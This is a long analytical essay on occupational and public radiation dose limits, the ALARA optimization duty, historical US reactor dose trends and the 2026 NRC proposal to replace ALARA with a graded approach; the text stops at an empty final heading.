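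None of this shows whether the duty to optimize caused the low doses, because the European countries in the table have that duty too. The comparison suggests that a reactor fleet can have low doses under either limit, as long as something other than the limit keeps doses down.

### Patients, who have no limit

Patients have no dose limit, but many countries set diagnostic reference levels for common examinations. A national body surveys hospitals for their typical dose for an examination, such as a chest X-ray, and usually sets the level so that three-quarters of the hospitals are at or below it. A hospital whose typical dose is higher should find out why and correct the cause if it can. The level does not cap any one patient's dose, since a larger patient may need more radiation for a usable image.

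Britain based its first national levels on a survey from the mid-1980s and has repeated the survey about every five years. Hart, Hillier and Wall (2007), in a review for the Health Protection Agency, found that the levels for conventional X-ray examinations in 2005 were 16% lower than in 2000 and typically less than half the original values. Because each new level comes from the latest survey, it falls as hospitals reduce their doses, and a hospital whose doses stay the same can eventually exceed it.

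Doses per examination can therefore fall by more than half without a limit. This is the best evidence among the five comparisons that a decline does not require a limit. It is weaker evidence that the reference levels caused the decline. Manufacturers were selling more sensitive film and later digital detectors at the same time, and hospitals would have bought some of it anyway. A hospital with an unusually high result in one survey will also tend to have a lower one in the next, because part of the first result was due to chance. A better test would compare similar hospitals with and without reference levels over the same years.

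Total medical exposure can rise even as each examination becomes better optimized. The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) reported in 2009 that the average American's dose from medical imaging had grown from about 0.5 mSv a year in the early 1980s to 3.0 mSv in 2006. Much of the growth came from CT scans. Reference levels govern how a hospital carries out a scan but don't limit how many scans doctors order, which is a question of justification.

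### Aircrew, who can do little about their dose

Airlines have few ways to reduce the cosmic radiation their crews receive. Enough shielding to make a difference would be too heavy to fly, and flying lower burns more fuel. An airline can move a pilot from polar routes to ones nearer the equator, where the Earth's magnetic field gives more protection, but another pilot then has to fly the polar route. European airlines must take dose into account when they schedule highly exposed crew, which is a limited form of optimization.

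Aircrew nevertheless stay far below 20 mSv a year. The dose rate at cruising altitude is around 0.005 mSv an hour, and European rules to prevent fatigue limit flying to 900 hours a year. Someone who spent all 900 hours at that altitude would receive 4.5 mSv. Reaching 20 mSv would take 4,000 hours in the air, which is physically possible but forbidden by the fatigue rules.

The NCRP estimated the average dose of American aircrew at about 3.1 mSv a year, roughly twice the current average for reactor workers with a measurable dose. Aircrew can do very little optimization, yet they average only about 6% of the American limit of 50 mSv. The reactor workers average about 3% after decades of optimization. Both averages are low, so the percentages alone don't show which group worked to reduce its dose.

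The trend in doses is more informative than their level. Reactor doses have fallen by nine-tenths since 1983, so somebody must have changed the reactors or the way people work in them. Aircrew doses rise and fall with the sun's eleven-year cycle and with how much people fly, but they have not fallen that much over the same period.

Doses in industrial radiography also depend heavily on the workplace. Some American firms test metal parts in a permanent shielded room, while others take their radioactive sources to pipelines and oil platforms. The NRC reported that in 2001, workers with a measurable dose averaged 0.7 mSv at the fixed sites and 6.8 mSv at firms that worked in the field. Both groups were subject to the same dose limit and ALARA duty.

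### Before and after the duty became enforceable

The duty to keep doses low became enforceable only in the 1990s, so that enforceable duty can't have caused low doses before then. From the early 1970s, federal regulations contained a statement that operators *should* make every reasonable effort to keep doses low. The rule of May 1991 replaced "should" with "shall", and operators had to comply by January 1994.

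The average dose per reactor had already fallen from 753 person-rem in 1983 to 333 by 1990, and it was down to 203 by 1994, the year compliance became compulsory. That drop of 550 person-rem was 79% of the total fall of 700 between 1983 and 2024. The average fell by about 11% a year before 1994 and by about 4% a year afterwards.

In 1968, before even the softer wording existed, 97% of monitored workers received less than 2 rem (20 mSv), according to the NRC. That record covered fewer than 37,000 people at certain kinds of facility, so it is only a rough baseline. Still, it shows that most doses were already low under a high limit before the US had a duty to optimize.

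These dates don't rule out the duty as a cause, for three reasons. First, the NRC proposed its new rule in 1986, so a company designing a repair programme that year could reasonably have planned for it. Such anticipation could explain some of the reductions between 1986 and 1991, but not the earlier ones.

The NRC's advice may also have influenced companies even though it was worded as "should." A company that needed the agency's approval for a new plant or a major change had good reason to show that it was following the advice. But the advice was already in place during the 1970s and did not prevent the high average dose of 1977.

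The third reason is that reductions get harder. Flushing a drain is cheap, but once every plant does it, the next reduction may require a new pump. If the easy measures had run out by 1994, doses might have levelled off or risen without an enforceable duty, and even a slower fall would be an achievement. The average fell by about the same proportion in both periods, 73% from 1983 to 1994 and 74% from 1994 to 2024, though the second fall took almost three times as long.

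Since 2016 the average collective dose has fallen only from 54 person-rem to 53. That is consistent with optimization, which is supposed to stop when further reductions cost more than they are worth, but also with operators having largely stopped trying to reduce doses.

### The owners' other motives

Industry programmes, as well as the law, encouraged companies to reduce doses. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island, to raise industry standards. INPO inspects and grades plants and compiles figures on their collective doses, so executives can see how their plants compare. A poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. These programmes started before doses began to fall, and the NRC attributes part of the decline to companies sharing methods.

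The NRC also ranks plants. It sorts them into quartiles by three-year average dose and uses the result to help plan how many inspection hours each plant gets. A plant in the worst quartile may therefore get more inspection hours even if all its doses were reasonable. This pressure comes from the regulator, but it depends on how a plant compares with others rather than on whether it has met its ALARA duty.

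A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an assumed price of $40 each, a day offline costs $960,000 in lost electricity sales. The average reactor's collective dose for all of 2024 comes to about $387,000 when valued at $7,300 per person-rem. An owner who placed no value on reducing dose would still pay a great deal to finish a repair a day sooner.

Owners got more electricity from their reactors as doses fell. American reactors produced 79% of their potential output in 1994 and 93% in 2024, so the lost share shrank from 21% to 7%. If dose were exactly proportional to lost output, this change alone would have cut the average dose from 203 person-rem to about 68, a drop of 135 person-rem compared with the actual drop of 150.

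But dose doesn't follow outage time nearly that closely. In 2009, outage hours rose by 12% and the NRC attributed a 9% rise in dose to them. The NRC recorded a rise in dose of only 1% in 2011, when hours rose by 32%, and a rise of 11% in 2021, when hours fell by 53%. The tasks crews perform during an outage evidently affect dose more than the outage's length does. For example, a reactor can sit idle for weeks with a broken generator while hardly anyone goes near a radioactive pipe. So 135 is best treated as a generous estimate.

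Starting work soon after shutdown can also raise doses, because dose rates near the coolant pipes may still be high, as they were at Callaway. An owner who cared only about restarting quickly would sometimes choose the higher dose.

**Better equipment.** Hinson found that steam generator work, valve repairs and routine inspections contributed most often to the high doses at the worst pressurized water reactors in 1991. Many owners later replaced their steam generators because corroded tubes leaked and reduced output. The new ones used more corrosion-resistant alloys and needed less repair, which lowered doses as a side effect.

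Differences between plants also suggest that newer technology, and not only optimization, lowered doses. From 1989 to 1991, Oyster Creek, which opened in 1969, averaged 802 person-rem a year, while the much newer Limerick plant averaged 109 per reactor. Both had boiling water reactors and operated under the same federal rules. But the newer technology was itself partly a product of optimization, because designers had learned from the older plants some ways to reduce dose.

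Fear of lawsuits probably explains little of the fall in doses at American reactors. In *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison* (1994), a federal appeals court held that the federal dose limits set the standard of care a nuclear operator owes workers. An operator whose records show doses under the limit therefore has a strong defence whether or not it optimized. It might still want to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial, but the ruling gives it a much stronger reason to stay under the limit than to go far below it.

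### How much each explanation can account for

Industrial radiography gives a rough idea of what the legal duty achieves without these other pressures. Radiography firms have the same ALARA duty as reactors, but they do not belong to INPO and do not lose a million dollars for each day of delay. Between 1999 and 2024, the average measurable dose fell 9% among radiography workers, from 5.5 to 5.0 mSv, and 40% among reactor workers, from 2.3 to 1.4 mSv.

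This comparison is only suggestive. Radiographers in the field have fewer ways to reduce their dose than a reactor crew, and the set of firms in the NRC's record changed as states took over their licences. Inspectors may also watch a small radiography firm less closely than a reactor. Even so, if the duty alone were enough, one would expect doses to fall more among the workers with the highest average dose.

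The dates put an outer bound on what the enforceable duty did at reactors:

| Period | Fall in average dose per reactor (person-rem) | What could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1990 | 420 | End of the Three Mile Island work (at most about 250), INPO's programmes, commercial motives, the older "should" wording |
| 1990–1994 | 130 | INPO's programmes, commercial motives, preparation for the enforceable duty |
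| 1994–2024 | 150 | The enforceable duty, INPO's programmes, shorter outages, new equipment |

If the enforceable duty caused the entire fall after 1990, it accounts for 280 of the 700 person-rem, or 40%. If it caused only the fall after 1994, it accounts for 21%. Its real share is probably smaller than either figure, because commercial motives and industry programmes continued throughout. Because those motives and programmes overlapped in every period, the dates alone can't separate their effects.

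These shares depend on counting in person-rem, which is the right measure of harm under LNT. Percentage cuts might better reflect how hard the operators worked. The fall from 333 to 53 person-rem is a cut of 84%, compared with 56% from 1983 to 1990, so by this measure more of the decline came in the period when the duty could have mattered.

The case that optimization caused the low doses is stronger for the practice than for the enforceable law. Removing cobalt, rehearsing repairs and flushing drains reduce dose whether an inspector, an INPO team or an accountant asked for them. An engineer who ordered temporary shielding in 1988 to meet an industry goal was optimizing, although no federal rule yet required it. The NEA credits the worldwide decline since the early 1990s to effective ALARA regulations, new technology, changes in plant design, better water chemistry and support from senior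 managers, but does not say how much each contributed. To work that out, someone would need the companies' records of why they paid for each measure and whether they would have paid for it without the rule.

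## Where limits still bind, and what they do when nobody reaches them

Only 130 of the roughly 90,000 people in the NRC's 2024 report received 20 mSv or more. A rule that changed only those 130 people's doses could matter a great deal to them but hardly change the average dose.

### Groups close to a limit

Some interventional clinicians, who guide instruments through a patient's body while watching live X-ray images, come close to the dose limit for the lens of the eye. In recommendations published in 2012, ICRP lowered its estimate of the dose that can cause cataracts from 1.5 grays to 0.5 and cut its recommended limit for the lens from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20. The European Union adopted the lower limit in 2013, while the American limit is still 150 mSv. A literature review in UNSCEAR's *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2022) found interventional staff whose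 eyes received more than 5 mSv in a quarter, a rate that would put them over 20 mSv in a year.

Optimization is difficult here because the clinician has to stay near the patient, whose body scatters X-rays in all directions. Protective glasses and shields help only if people use them. Eye doses are also hard to measure. Few dosimeters fit close to the eye, and one worn at the collar can greatly overstate the dose to an eye behind protective glasses. A hospital that doesn't know its staff's eye doses can't easily tell which protections are worth paying for. Of the 24 countries that sent UNSCEAR data on diagnostic radiology, only three included eye doses. Their averages were below 7 mSv, but the busiest clinicians may have received much more.

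Underground miners are exposed to radon. A mine can't remove the source, so it relies mainly on ventilation, which costs money and has to follow the work as the tunnels advance. Uranium mining had the highest average dose of any part of the nuclear fuel cycle in 2010–2014, at 2.8 mSv a year. Underground doses can be much higher. The *1997 Report on Occupational Radiation Exposures in Canada* (Sont and Ashmore, 1997) lists 468 underground uranium miners in 1996, who averaged 9.6 mSv. Fifty-five of them received more than 20 mSv.

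Whether a miner exceeds a dose limit can depend on the choice of conversion factor. Mines record radon exposure in working level months, a unit that combines the concentration of radon's decay products with the time spent breathing them. ICRP used to count each working level month as 5 mSv and now counts it as 12 mSv in mines. UNSCEAR reviewed the evidence on lung cancer and kept its own factor, which works out at about 5.7 mSv. A miner with two working level months in a year has received 24 mSv by ICRP's current factor and about 11 mSv by UNSCEAR's.

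Industrial radiographers made up most of the Americans at or above 20 mSv in 2024. Their sources have to be strong enough to produce an image through steel, so a firm can't weaken them much. Crews in the field have no fixed shielding, so they depend on distance and speed, and a single mistake can add a lot of dose. UNSCEAR's review found that some radiographers' eyes received up to 60 milligrays a year, about three times ICRP's current limit. In Canada in 1996, 78 of 2,105 radiographers received more than 20 mSv, and five of them received more than 50. The Canadian figures were preliminary, and investigators sometimes conclude that a badge received a high dose while nobody was wearing it.

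Contractors who move between nuclear plants may receive doses at several of them, but each plant optimizes only its own work. The formula X + aS doesn't account for who receives the dose, so it gives a plant no reason to spare a welder who has already received 15 mSv elsewhere. Because of the annual limit, each plant still has a reason to ask about a worker's earlier doses.

### The hybrid lognormal model

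A worker's dose is roughly the dose rate times the hours worked times the fraction of radiation that gets through the shielding. When many chance factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the sum tends towards a bell curve. Doses then follow a lognormal distribution, in which most workers receive little and a few receive a great deal.

A lognormal distribution has no upper bound. Suppose the median dose is 1 mSv and about one worker in six receives more than 4 mSv. About 24 workers in 10,000 would then receive more than 50 mSv. If the limit is 50 mSv, somebody has to intervene before those 24 reach it.

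In 1965, Gale found signs of such intervention in British records, as Kumazawa, Toyota and Katoh recount in *Quantitative Assessment of Risk Perception for Low Dose Risk*. Doses at an atomic research centre in 1963 followed the lognormal curve up to about 16 mSv and then fell below it. Gale suggested that people tried to reduce a worker's dose if it was building up too fast early in the year.

In 1981 two Japanese researchers, Kumazawa and Numakunai, published a model of this effect. In the ordinary lognormal model, each step of work adds a random proportion ε of the dose X that a worker has received so far:

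ΔX = εX.

The hybrid lognormal model adds a brake, whose strength is ρ:

ΔX = εX / (1 + ρX).

Suppose ρ is 0.1 per mSv and a job would normally add 10% to a worker's dose. Someone who has already received 1 mSv gets another 0.09 mSv instead of 0.1 mSv, so the brake has little effect. Someone at 10 mSv gets another 0.5 mSv instead of 1 mSv, and someone at 40 mSv gets another 0.8 mSv instead of 4 mSv.

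Rearranging the second equation gives ε = ΔX/X + ρΔX. Adding up these random terms over a year gives ln(ρX) + ρX, apart from a constant, and this quantity follows a bell curve. The distribution is almost lognormal at low doses, where the logarithm dominates, but at high doses ρX dominates and the number of people falls off much faster as the dose rises.

### What the fitted curves showed

The lognormal curve was a poor fit to American reactor workers' doses in 1986, and the worst of several curves that Kumazawa compared in *Reappraisal of the Reference Dose Distribution in the UNSCEAR 1977 Report*. The best fit was a variant of the hybrid curve with a fixed upper end. All the curves had an average of 2.6 mSv and put practically nobody above 50 mSv. But Kumazawa's parameters for the lognormal curve imply that about 115 of the 161,656 workers would have received more than 20 mSv, while those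 for the hybrid curve imply about 3,000.

Several thousand people seem to have received doses of a few tens of mSv, and almost nobody received more than 50. Kumazawa reads this as strong control of doses below 50 mSv. But American law then still allowed some workers more than 50 mSv in a year, so companies were partly enforcing their own ceiling.

By 2006 the strong control appeared below about 25 mSv, which is half the legal limit and closer to company approval levels such as Exelon's 20 mSv. The control looked weaker when Kumazawa used figures that combined each person's doses from different plants, as one would expect if plants watch the doses they give more closely than a contractor's total dose.

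A good fit doesn't prove that a limit compressed the doses, since the limit does not appear in the hybrid formula. Sont and Ashmore fitted the hybrid curve to the 1995 doses for each job in the Canadian register. Underground uranium miners had a ρ of 0.31, and 53 of the 386 received more than 20 mSv. Surface miners had a ρ of 1.03, which means their curve compressed high doses more, although only one of the 154 received more than 5 mSv. Hardly any manager would have stepped in to keep those surface miners under 50 mSv. Fixed shifts or a fairly uniform workplace could also have prevented very high doses. The hybrid curve also becomes lognormal when ρ is close to zero, so its best fit can never be worse than the lognormal's.

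Gale's comparison of two years is better evidence that the limit matters. In 1954, when the British standard was 150 mSv a year, doses departed from the lognormal curve at about 27 mSv. By 1963, when the standard was falling to 50 mSv, they departed from it at about 16 mSv. The departure involved about 70 of 2,240 workers in 1954 and about 190 of 570 in 1963. The departure point fell along with the limit, as expected if the limit affects doses, but two years of data can't rule out other changes in the work as the cause.

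### One specialist or six workers

Suppose a specialist would receive 60 mSv doing a repair alone. Six less experienced workers could share the job and receive 15 mSv each, for a higher total of 90 person-mSv, because each has to reach the place and learn the task. An employer who minimizes collective dose would choose the specialist, but a limit of 50 mSv per worker forbids that.

The employer can still use the specialist for part of the work. If the job divides into six equal parts, the specialist receives 10 mSv for each part they do, and anyone else receives 15 mSv.

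| Arrangement | Highest individual dose | Collective dose |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist does all six parts | 60 mSv | 60 person-mSv |
| Specialist does five parts, one other worker does one | 50 mSv | 65 person-mSv |
| Specialist does two parts, four other workers do one each | 20 mSv | 80 person-mSv |
| Six other workers do one part each | 15 mSv | 90 person-mSv |

The smallest possible collective dose is 65 person-mSv with a limit of 50 mSv and 80 person-mSv with a limit of 20 mSv. Lowering the limit by 1 mSv therefore adds half a person-mSv. Counting only dose, the limit's shadow price in this example is $365 per millisievert at the NRC's current value.

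Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, sharing the job equally among six workers causes 50% more expected harm than using the specialist, so someone who cares only about total harm should oppose the limit here. The case for the limit is that, without it, the specialist would bear an added risk of about 1 in 330 so that six other people could avoid about 1 in 1,300 each. Most people would hesitate to ask that of one worker, even a willing and well-paid one. ICRP recommends dose constraints to avoid such "severely inequitable outcomes" (quoted in ICRPaedia), and the same reasoning applies to limits.

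The unfairness can build up over time, because an employer who picks the most efficient person this year will probably pick the same person next year. *A study of worker dose distributions with respect to icrp dose limitation* (1986) reported that doses are not distributed at random from year to year. Of the 1,038 people in the Canadian register who worked as underground uranium miners between 1991 and 1995, 63 accumulated more than 100 mSv in those five years, and they received 29% of the group's total dose. A limit averaging 20 mSv a year over the five years would have constrained those 63, while a limit of 50 mSv in any single year might not have.

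An employer could also put a higher price on high individual doses, as in the valve example. But if training six people cost enough, the employer would still pay the higher price and send in the specialist.

### Effects of a limit that nobody reaches

Companies may choose their working levels with the legal limit in mind. Exelon and the owner of Sizewell B both set their first approval level at around half the limit, so a lower limit may lead companies to lower their own levels. Two companies are weak evidence, though, and Exelon may have followed ICRP instead.

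The limit also determines who has to wear a dosimeter, because American rules require monitoring at 10% of a limit, which is 5 mSv a year for effective dose and 15 mSv for the lens of the eye. If the NRC adopted ICRP's limit of 20 mSv for the lens, the threshold for monitoring the lens would fall to 2 mSv. A cardiologist whose eyes receive 12 mSv a year would then need eye monitoring, and the hospital would have the measurements it needs to optimize protection.

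A limit makes a breach easy to prove in court. Exceeding one breaks the regulations in most countries, according to ICRPaedia, and a dose record is usually enough to show it. No one has to work out what the employer should have done differently, as the NRC had to at Callaway. If a court treats the limit as the standard of care, a worker who received 55 mSv can use it to show a breach, and an employer can use it as a defense when the dose was below the limit.

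Limits also remove options before anyone compares costs. An engineer who knows that a plant layout would give its operators 80 mSv a year won't work out what it would save, because the plant could not legally run. We can't tell from dose records how often this happens, because the rejected plants are never built.

An employer bound by a 50 mSv limit could not offer missions of about six months on the International Space Station, however carefully it planned them. UNSCEAR cites measurements on 19 crew members, who averaged 72 mSv on missions of that length. Space agencies set separate limits for their astronauts.

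### Typical doses and the highest doses

Limits seldom determine the typical dose. American pressurized water reactors have about the same collective dose as Spanish ones, despite the higher American limit of 50 mSv, and most American reactor workers are too far below that limit for it to prompt a manager to intervene. This comparison covers only limits between 20 and 50 mSv, so it can't show what would happen without any limit. It also doesn't rule out that limits excluded some high-dose designs in both countries decades ago.

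The limit matters much more for the people with the highest doses and for the options an employer may consider. Suppose abolishing it gave each of the 130 Americans with doses of 20 mSv or more another 75 mSv a year. The average measurable dose in the NRC's report would rise only from 1.6 to 1.8 mSv, but each of those 130 people would face an added risk of about 1 in 270 every year.

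## Keeping the limits and removing the duty to go lower

The United States may soon remove the duty to optimize while keeping the main dose limits, which would be a rough test of what the duty achieves. Doses should rise if the duty has been holding them down, but hardly change if commercial motives and professional habit have kept them low. The results will be hard to interpret, because the proposal would also loosen some limits and employers could go on optimizing voluntarily.

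### From the executive order to the proposed rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050 and required the NRC to rewrite its regulations accordingly, which included reconsidering both LNT and ALARA. The order gave the agency nine months to propose new rules and eighteen to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*.

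Idaho National Laboratory, a federal centre for energy research, published a review of radiation standards in July 2025. According to the NRC, the laboratory questioned the evidence of harm below 100 mSv and suggested a higher public limit, partly to make people more accepting of radiation. The NRC decided to keep the general limit at 1 mSv.

The Department of Energy (DOE) moved faster. By late July 2026 it had already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott.

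The NRC released its proposal on July 1, 2026, about four months after the order's deadline, and took comments until August 31. Press coverage up to early September reported no final rule, which the order requires by around November 23, 2026. The rule would take effect 30 days after publication, which Texas Public Radio thought could happen early in 2027.

### What would stay the same

The general limits would remain at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public. The NRC would also keep LNT as the basis for its standards, because it found no alternative ready for use. It rejected a "go/no-go" system, in which an operator would only have to show that doses were under the limit, because nobody has established a dose that carries no cancer risk.

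Keeping LNT makes it harder to explain why the duty should be removed, because reducing doses below the limit would prevent as much expected harm as before. The NRC answers that the limits alone provide "adequate protection", the legal standard it has to meet. In its view, the purpose of reducing doses below the public limit is to keep a margin so that nobody exceeds it, whereas under ALARA a lower dose was worthwhile in itself if it was cheap enough to achieve.

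The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 press release, *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards*, describes the dose limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects". That is fair for direct injuries to tissue but doubtful for cancer, because the agency's own proposal cites evidence that any threshold for cancer would lie well below the limit for workers.

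### Measures triggered at set doses

In place of ALARA, the NRC would require a "graded approach to dose management". Operators would have to take stronger protective measures as doses passed set thresholds, to give reasonable assurance that nobody exceeded a limit. The proposal gives these examples:

| Expected annual dose | What the operator would do |
|---|---|
| Worker above 1 mSv | Train the worker in radiation safety |
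| Worker above 5 mSv | Monitor the worker's dose |
| Worker above 50 mSv | Use a special procedure for exceeding the annual limit |
| Member of the public at 0.25 mSv or more | Compare the cost of further protection with the value of the dose it would avoid |

The existing training and monitoring rules help people control their doses but don't require anyone to reduce them. The examples add no compulsory step between 5 and 50 mSv, where a worker's added risk is largest.

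The NRC plans to fill this gap with guidance issued after the rule. The guidance would let an operator compare the cost of shielding, robots or extra staff with a value such as $5,200 per person-rem. If a measure cost more than that per person-rem avoided, the operator could skip it, as long as the dose stayed within the legal limit. The public trigger of 0.25 mSv would also come from guidance, and operators could propose other methods.

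This is close to the published stopping point discussed earlier. In the valve repair, it would excuse the employer from paying for rehearsal, which costs $7,500 per person-rem. It is less clear whether an inspector could object if the employer also skipped the shielding, which costs $2,500 per person-rem. The NRC explains in much more detail when an operator may decline a measure than when it must adopt one. Its definition ties protective measures to staying under the limit, and a crew receiving 20 mSv each is unlikely to exceed 50 mSv.

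If inspectors could still insist on the shielding, the reform would put a price on the duty to reduce doses further rather than abolish it. The NRC similarly calls the graded approach an application of optimization and argues that it satisfies the country's international commitments. But the NRC would also treat compliance with its regulations as evidence that an operator had optimized, so inspectors could demand little beyond the training, monitoring and other precautions the regulations list.

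### Limits that could stretch

The proposal would let an employer authorize a worker to receive up to 100 mSv in one year by drawing on allowance left over from earlier years. The unused allowance, in mSv, is

5 × 50 − (dose so far this year + doses in the previous four years).

Someone who received 2 mSv in each of the last four years and 2 mSv so far this year would have 240 mSv unused, and could receive another 98 mSv this year before reaching the cap of 100 mSv. Someone who received 45 mSv in each of the last four years could receive only 70 mSv this year.

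The most a worker could receive over five years would still be 250 mSv, so under LNT the highest permitted long-term risk would hardly change. But workers with low past doses could receive higher doses later, and nearly every reactor worker would qualify for a 100 mSv year, with an added risk of about 1 in 200.

In the previous section's example, the specialist could then legally do the whole repair and receive 60 mSv. The collective dose would fall from at least 65 person-mSv under the present limit to 60, but one person would receive all of it. The NRC says that plants occasionally add shielding or spread a job over more workers to keep individuals under the limit, at a cost that it thinks the risk may not justify. If they do, the 50 mSv limit sometimes binds at reactors, even though nobody there reached 30 mSv in 2024.

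The employer would have to approve the extra dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker the expected dose and risk. Minors and workers who had declared a pregnancy could not take part, and the procedure would not cover the lens of the eye.

A similar procedure has existed since 1991, but it requires a worker's lifetime dose history, and the NRC has never received a report of anyone using it. The agency attributes this to the paperwork, though employers may also have had little need for the procedure.

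The proposal would let operators ask for a public dose limit above 1 mSv for visitors, delivery drivers and others who enter land the operators control. Operators can already request up to 5 mSv for people outside the site, and the proposal would remove that ceiling. The NRC would decide case by case and expects to reserve approvals outside the site for short periods or small populations. Family members who care for patients treated with radioactive drugs could agree to receive up to 20 mSv while the patient is in hospital and up to 50 mSv after the patient goes home.

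**Releases to air and water.** The NRC would raise the constraint on airborne emissions from facilities other than power reactors from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, and use the new figure in its criteria for reactors too. An operator that exceeded 0.25 mSv would have to report its releases and consider reducing them. If no reduction was worth its cost, the operator could propose a higher constraint below the public limit. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the old value adds a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 2,900, and 70 years at the new value adds about 1 in 1,150.

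The higher constraint may not matter much for existing facilities. The EPA studied air emissions from 412 facilities when it judged whether the NRC's rules were strict enough. Most exposed nobody to more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none exposed anyone to more than 0.1 mSv.

### The estimated savings and the missing doses

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.53 million a year and federal and state regulators nearly $1 million. At the electricity price assumed earlier, one large reactor earns $9.53 million in ten days. The saving is surprisingly small if ALARA has been as expensive as its critics claim.

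There are several possible reasons. The NRC doesn't expect existing operators to change much, and it says it could not quantify some of the savings, which could include lower costs for building new reactors. Much of the savings it could quantify comes from reduced paperwork. The proposal would save roughly 37,000 hours of paperwork each year, about nine-tenths of it through changes to the rules for industrial radiography.

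The NRC currently values a person-rem at $7,300, so industry's estimated saving of $9.53 million is equivalent to about 1,300 person-rem. The workers covered by the NRC's 2024 report received a collective dose of 6,816 person-rem. If the reform raised that dose by more than about a fifth, the added harm would outweigh the saving. This threshold would be lower if the total included workers at hospitals and state-licensed firms, and higher if the unquantified savings are large.

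The agency's summary of costs and benefits doesn't estimate how much doses would change. *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, accuses the draft regulatory analysis of counting higher exposure of workers and the public as a benefit without calculating that benefit.

This is the group's reading, and much depends on the exact wording of the analysis. An employer may save money if it is free to plan a higher dose, but the dose itself is a cost in the NRC's own method. A complete analysis would estimate both the saving and the extra dose.

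### What supporters and critics expect

The NRC expects existing radiation protection programmes to comply with the new rule as they are. McDermott reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, doesn't foresee major changes at today's large reactors but thinks clearer requirements would let companies design small new reactors faster.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks companies would lose their incentive to keep up protective practices if the duty were removed. The NRC also credits those practices, saying that workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits because of dose management "generally founded on ALARA practices". But it doesn't think companies need a legal duty to continue the worthwhile ones.

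Some radiation specialists share the NRC's complaint. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA was "a fair idea" but had pushed companies into increasingly strict measures. She also objected that people disagree about what is reasonable. Her criticism is consistent with either repealing the duty or defining it better.

Advocates of nuclear power have given the proposal qualified support. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* calls it a legitimate opportunity to modernize, but argues that it needs coordination across federal law. A lack of coordination could cause trouble over the new constraint on emissions, for example. The EPA withdrew its own air rules for NRC-licensed facilities because it judged the NRC's strict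 enough. If it judged the looser constraint inadequate, operators might again have two sets of rules to follow.

According to McGuire, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supports keeping LNT but has concerns about other parts of the proposal. *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* (Greenwald, 2026) had already set out the Alliance's position that any change should rest on the best available science and a process that maintains public trust. A company that wants to build a reactor near a town has a practical reason to care about that trust.

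### Which results would support each side

A rise in doses would support the claim that the duty had been keeping them down, but it would not show that the repeal was a mistake. That depends on how much money operators saved for each extra person-rem. Suppose one plant cuts its spending on protection by $400,000 a year and its collective dose rises by 10 person-rem. It had been paying $40,000 to avoid each person-rem, far above the NRC's value, so the agency's complaint would be right about that plant. If another plant saves only $20,000 for the same rise, it had been paying $2,000 to avoid each person-rem, which is below that value, and the repeal has done more harm than good there.

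| Result after operators drop ALARA | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Spending and doses both stay about the same | Operators had other reasons to optimize |
| Spending falls and doses stay about the same | The duty had been paying for measures that achieved little |
| Doses rise, with more than $7,300 saved per extra person-rem | The duty lowered doses, but at too high a price |
| Doses rise, with less than $7,300 saved per extra person-rem | The duty had been buying worthwhile protection |

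The NRC's position is compatible with any of the first three results, while Lyman's worry best fits the last result. Researchers can't distinguish the last two results from dose records alone. They would also need spending figures, which operators don't have to publish with their doses.

One year's doses won't show much about the effect of removing the duty, because the average per reactor can change by around 10% for ordinary reasons such as the mix of repairs. A 20% rise in a three-year average would be stronger evidence. So would a clear increase in the number of reactor workers or radiographers who receive 20 mSv or more in a year (17 and 102 in 2024). Removing the duty may affect radiography more than reactors, because radiography firms have fewer commercial reasons to keep doses low.

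DOE sites could provide the earliest figures. But a few difficult clean-up jobs could shift their average, so analysts should compare sites doing similar work before and after the policy change.

Researchers could learn a great deal by comparing similar radiography firms in states with and without the duty, but under the proposal the NRC would also require the Agreement States to delete ALARA from their own rules. States will probably finish at different times, which may leave a short period for comparison, but someone would have to collect the doses during it.

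Changes in reporting could also distort the national record. The proposal would introduce a threshold for reporting monitoring results, which could raise the average measurable dose even if nobody's exposure changed.

### Why new reactors may show an effect first

Owners of existing plants have already paid for much of their radiation protection. The shielding walls are in place, many plants have replaced parts that contained cobalt, and crews know how to rehearse a repair. Removing shielding would cost money and save nothing. Owners could cut back on training or planning, but that might lengthen outages, which cost far more than the training.

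The designer of a new reactor still has to decide how much shielding to build. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thicker wall costs $1 million and would prevent 4 person-rem of exposure a year for 60 years. Without discounting the later years, the wall would prevent 240 person-rem at about $4,200 each, so it is worth building whether a person-rem is valued at $5,200 or $7,300. With ALARA in force, an NRC reviewer could ask why a design lacked the wall. Under the new rule, a designer who showed that doses would stay within the limits might not have to justify leaving it out. Adding the wall after construction would cost much more, so the omission could raise doses for decades.

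The effect would appear in licence applications years before dose records, because designers have to estimate doses before anyone works at a plant. The best comparison would be between versions of the same design from before and after the rule. If the later version had thinner walls and higher predicted doses, researchers could calculate how much the designer saved for each additional person-rem.

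Even this comparison would have problems. The NRC would also relax the dose criteria for some hypothetical accidents, from 25 or 63 mSv at nearby locations to 100 mSv, which could change a design. On the same day it proposed a second rule, on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). A company that hopes to sell its reactor in Europe must still satisfy the duty to optimize there, so it may keep the wall in every version.

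### Why unchanged doses would be hard to interpret

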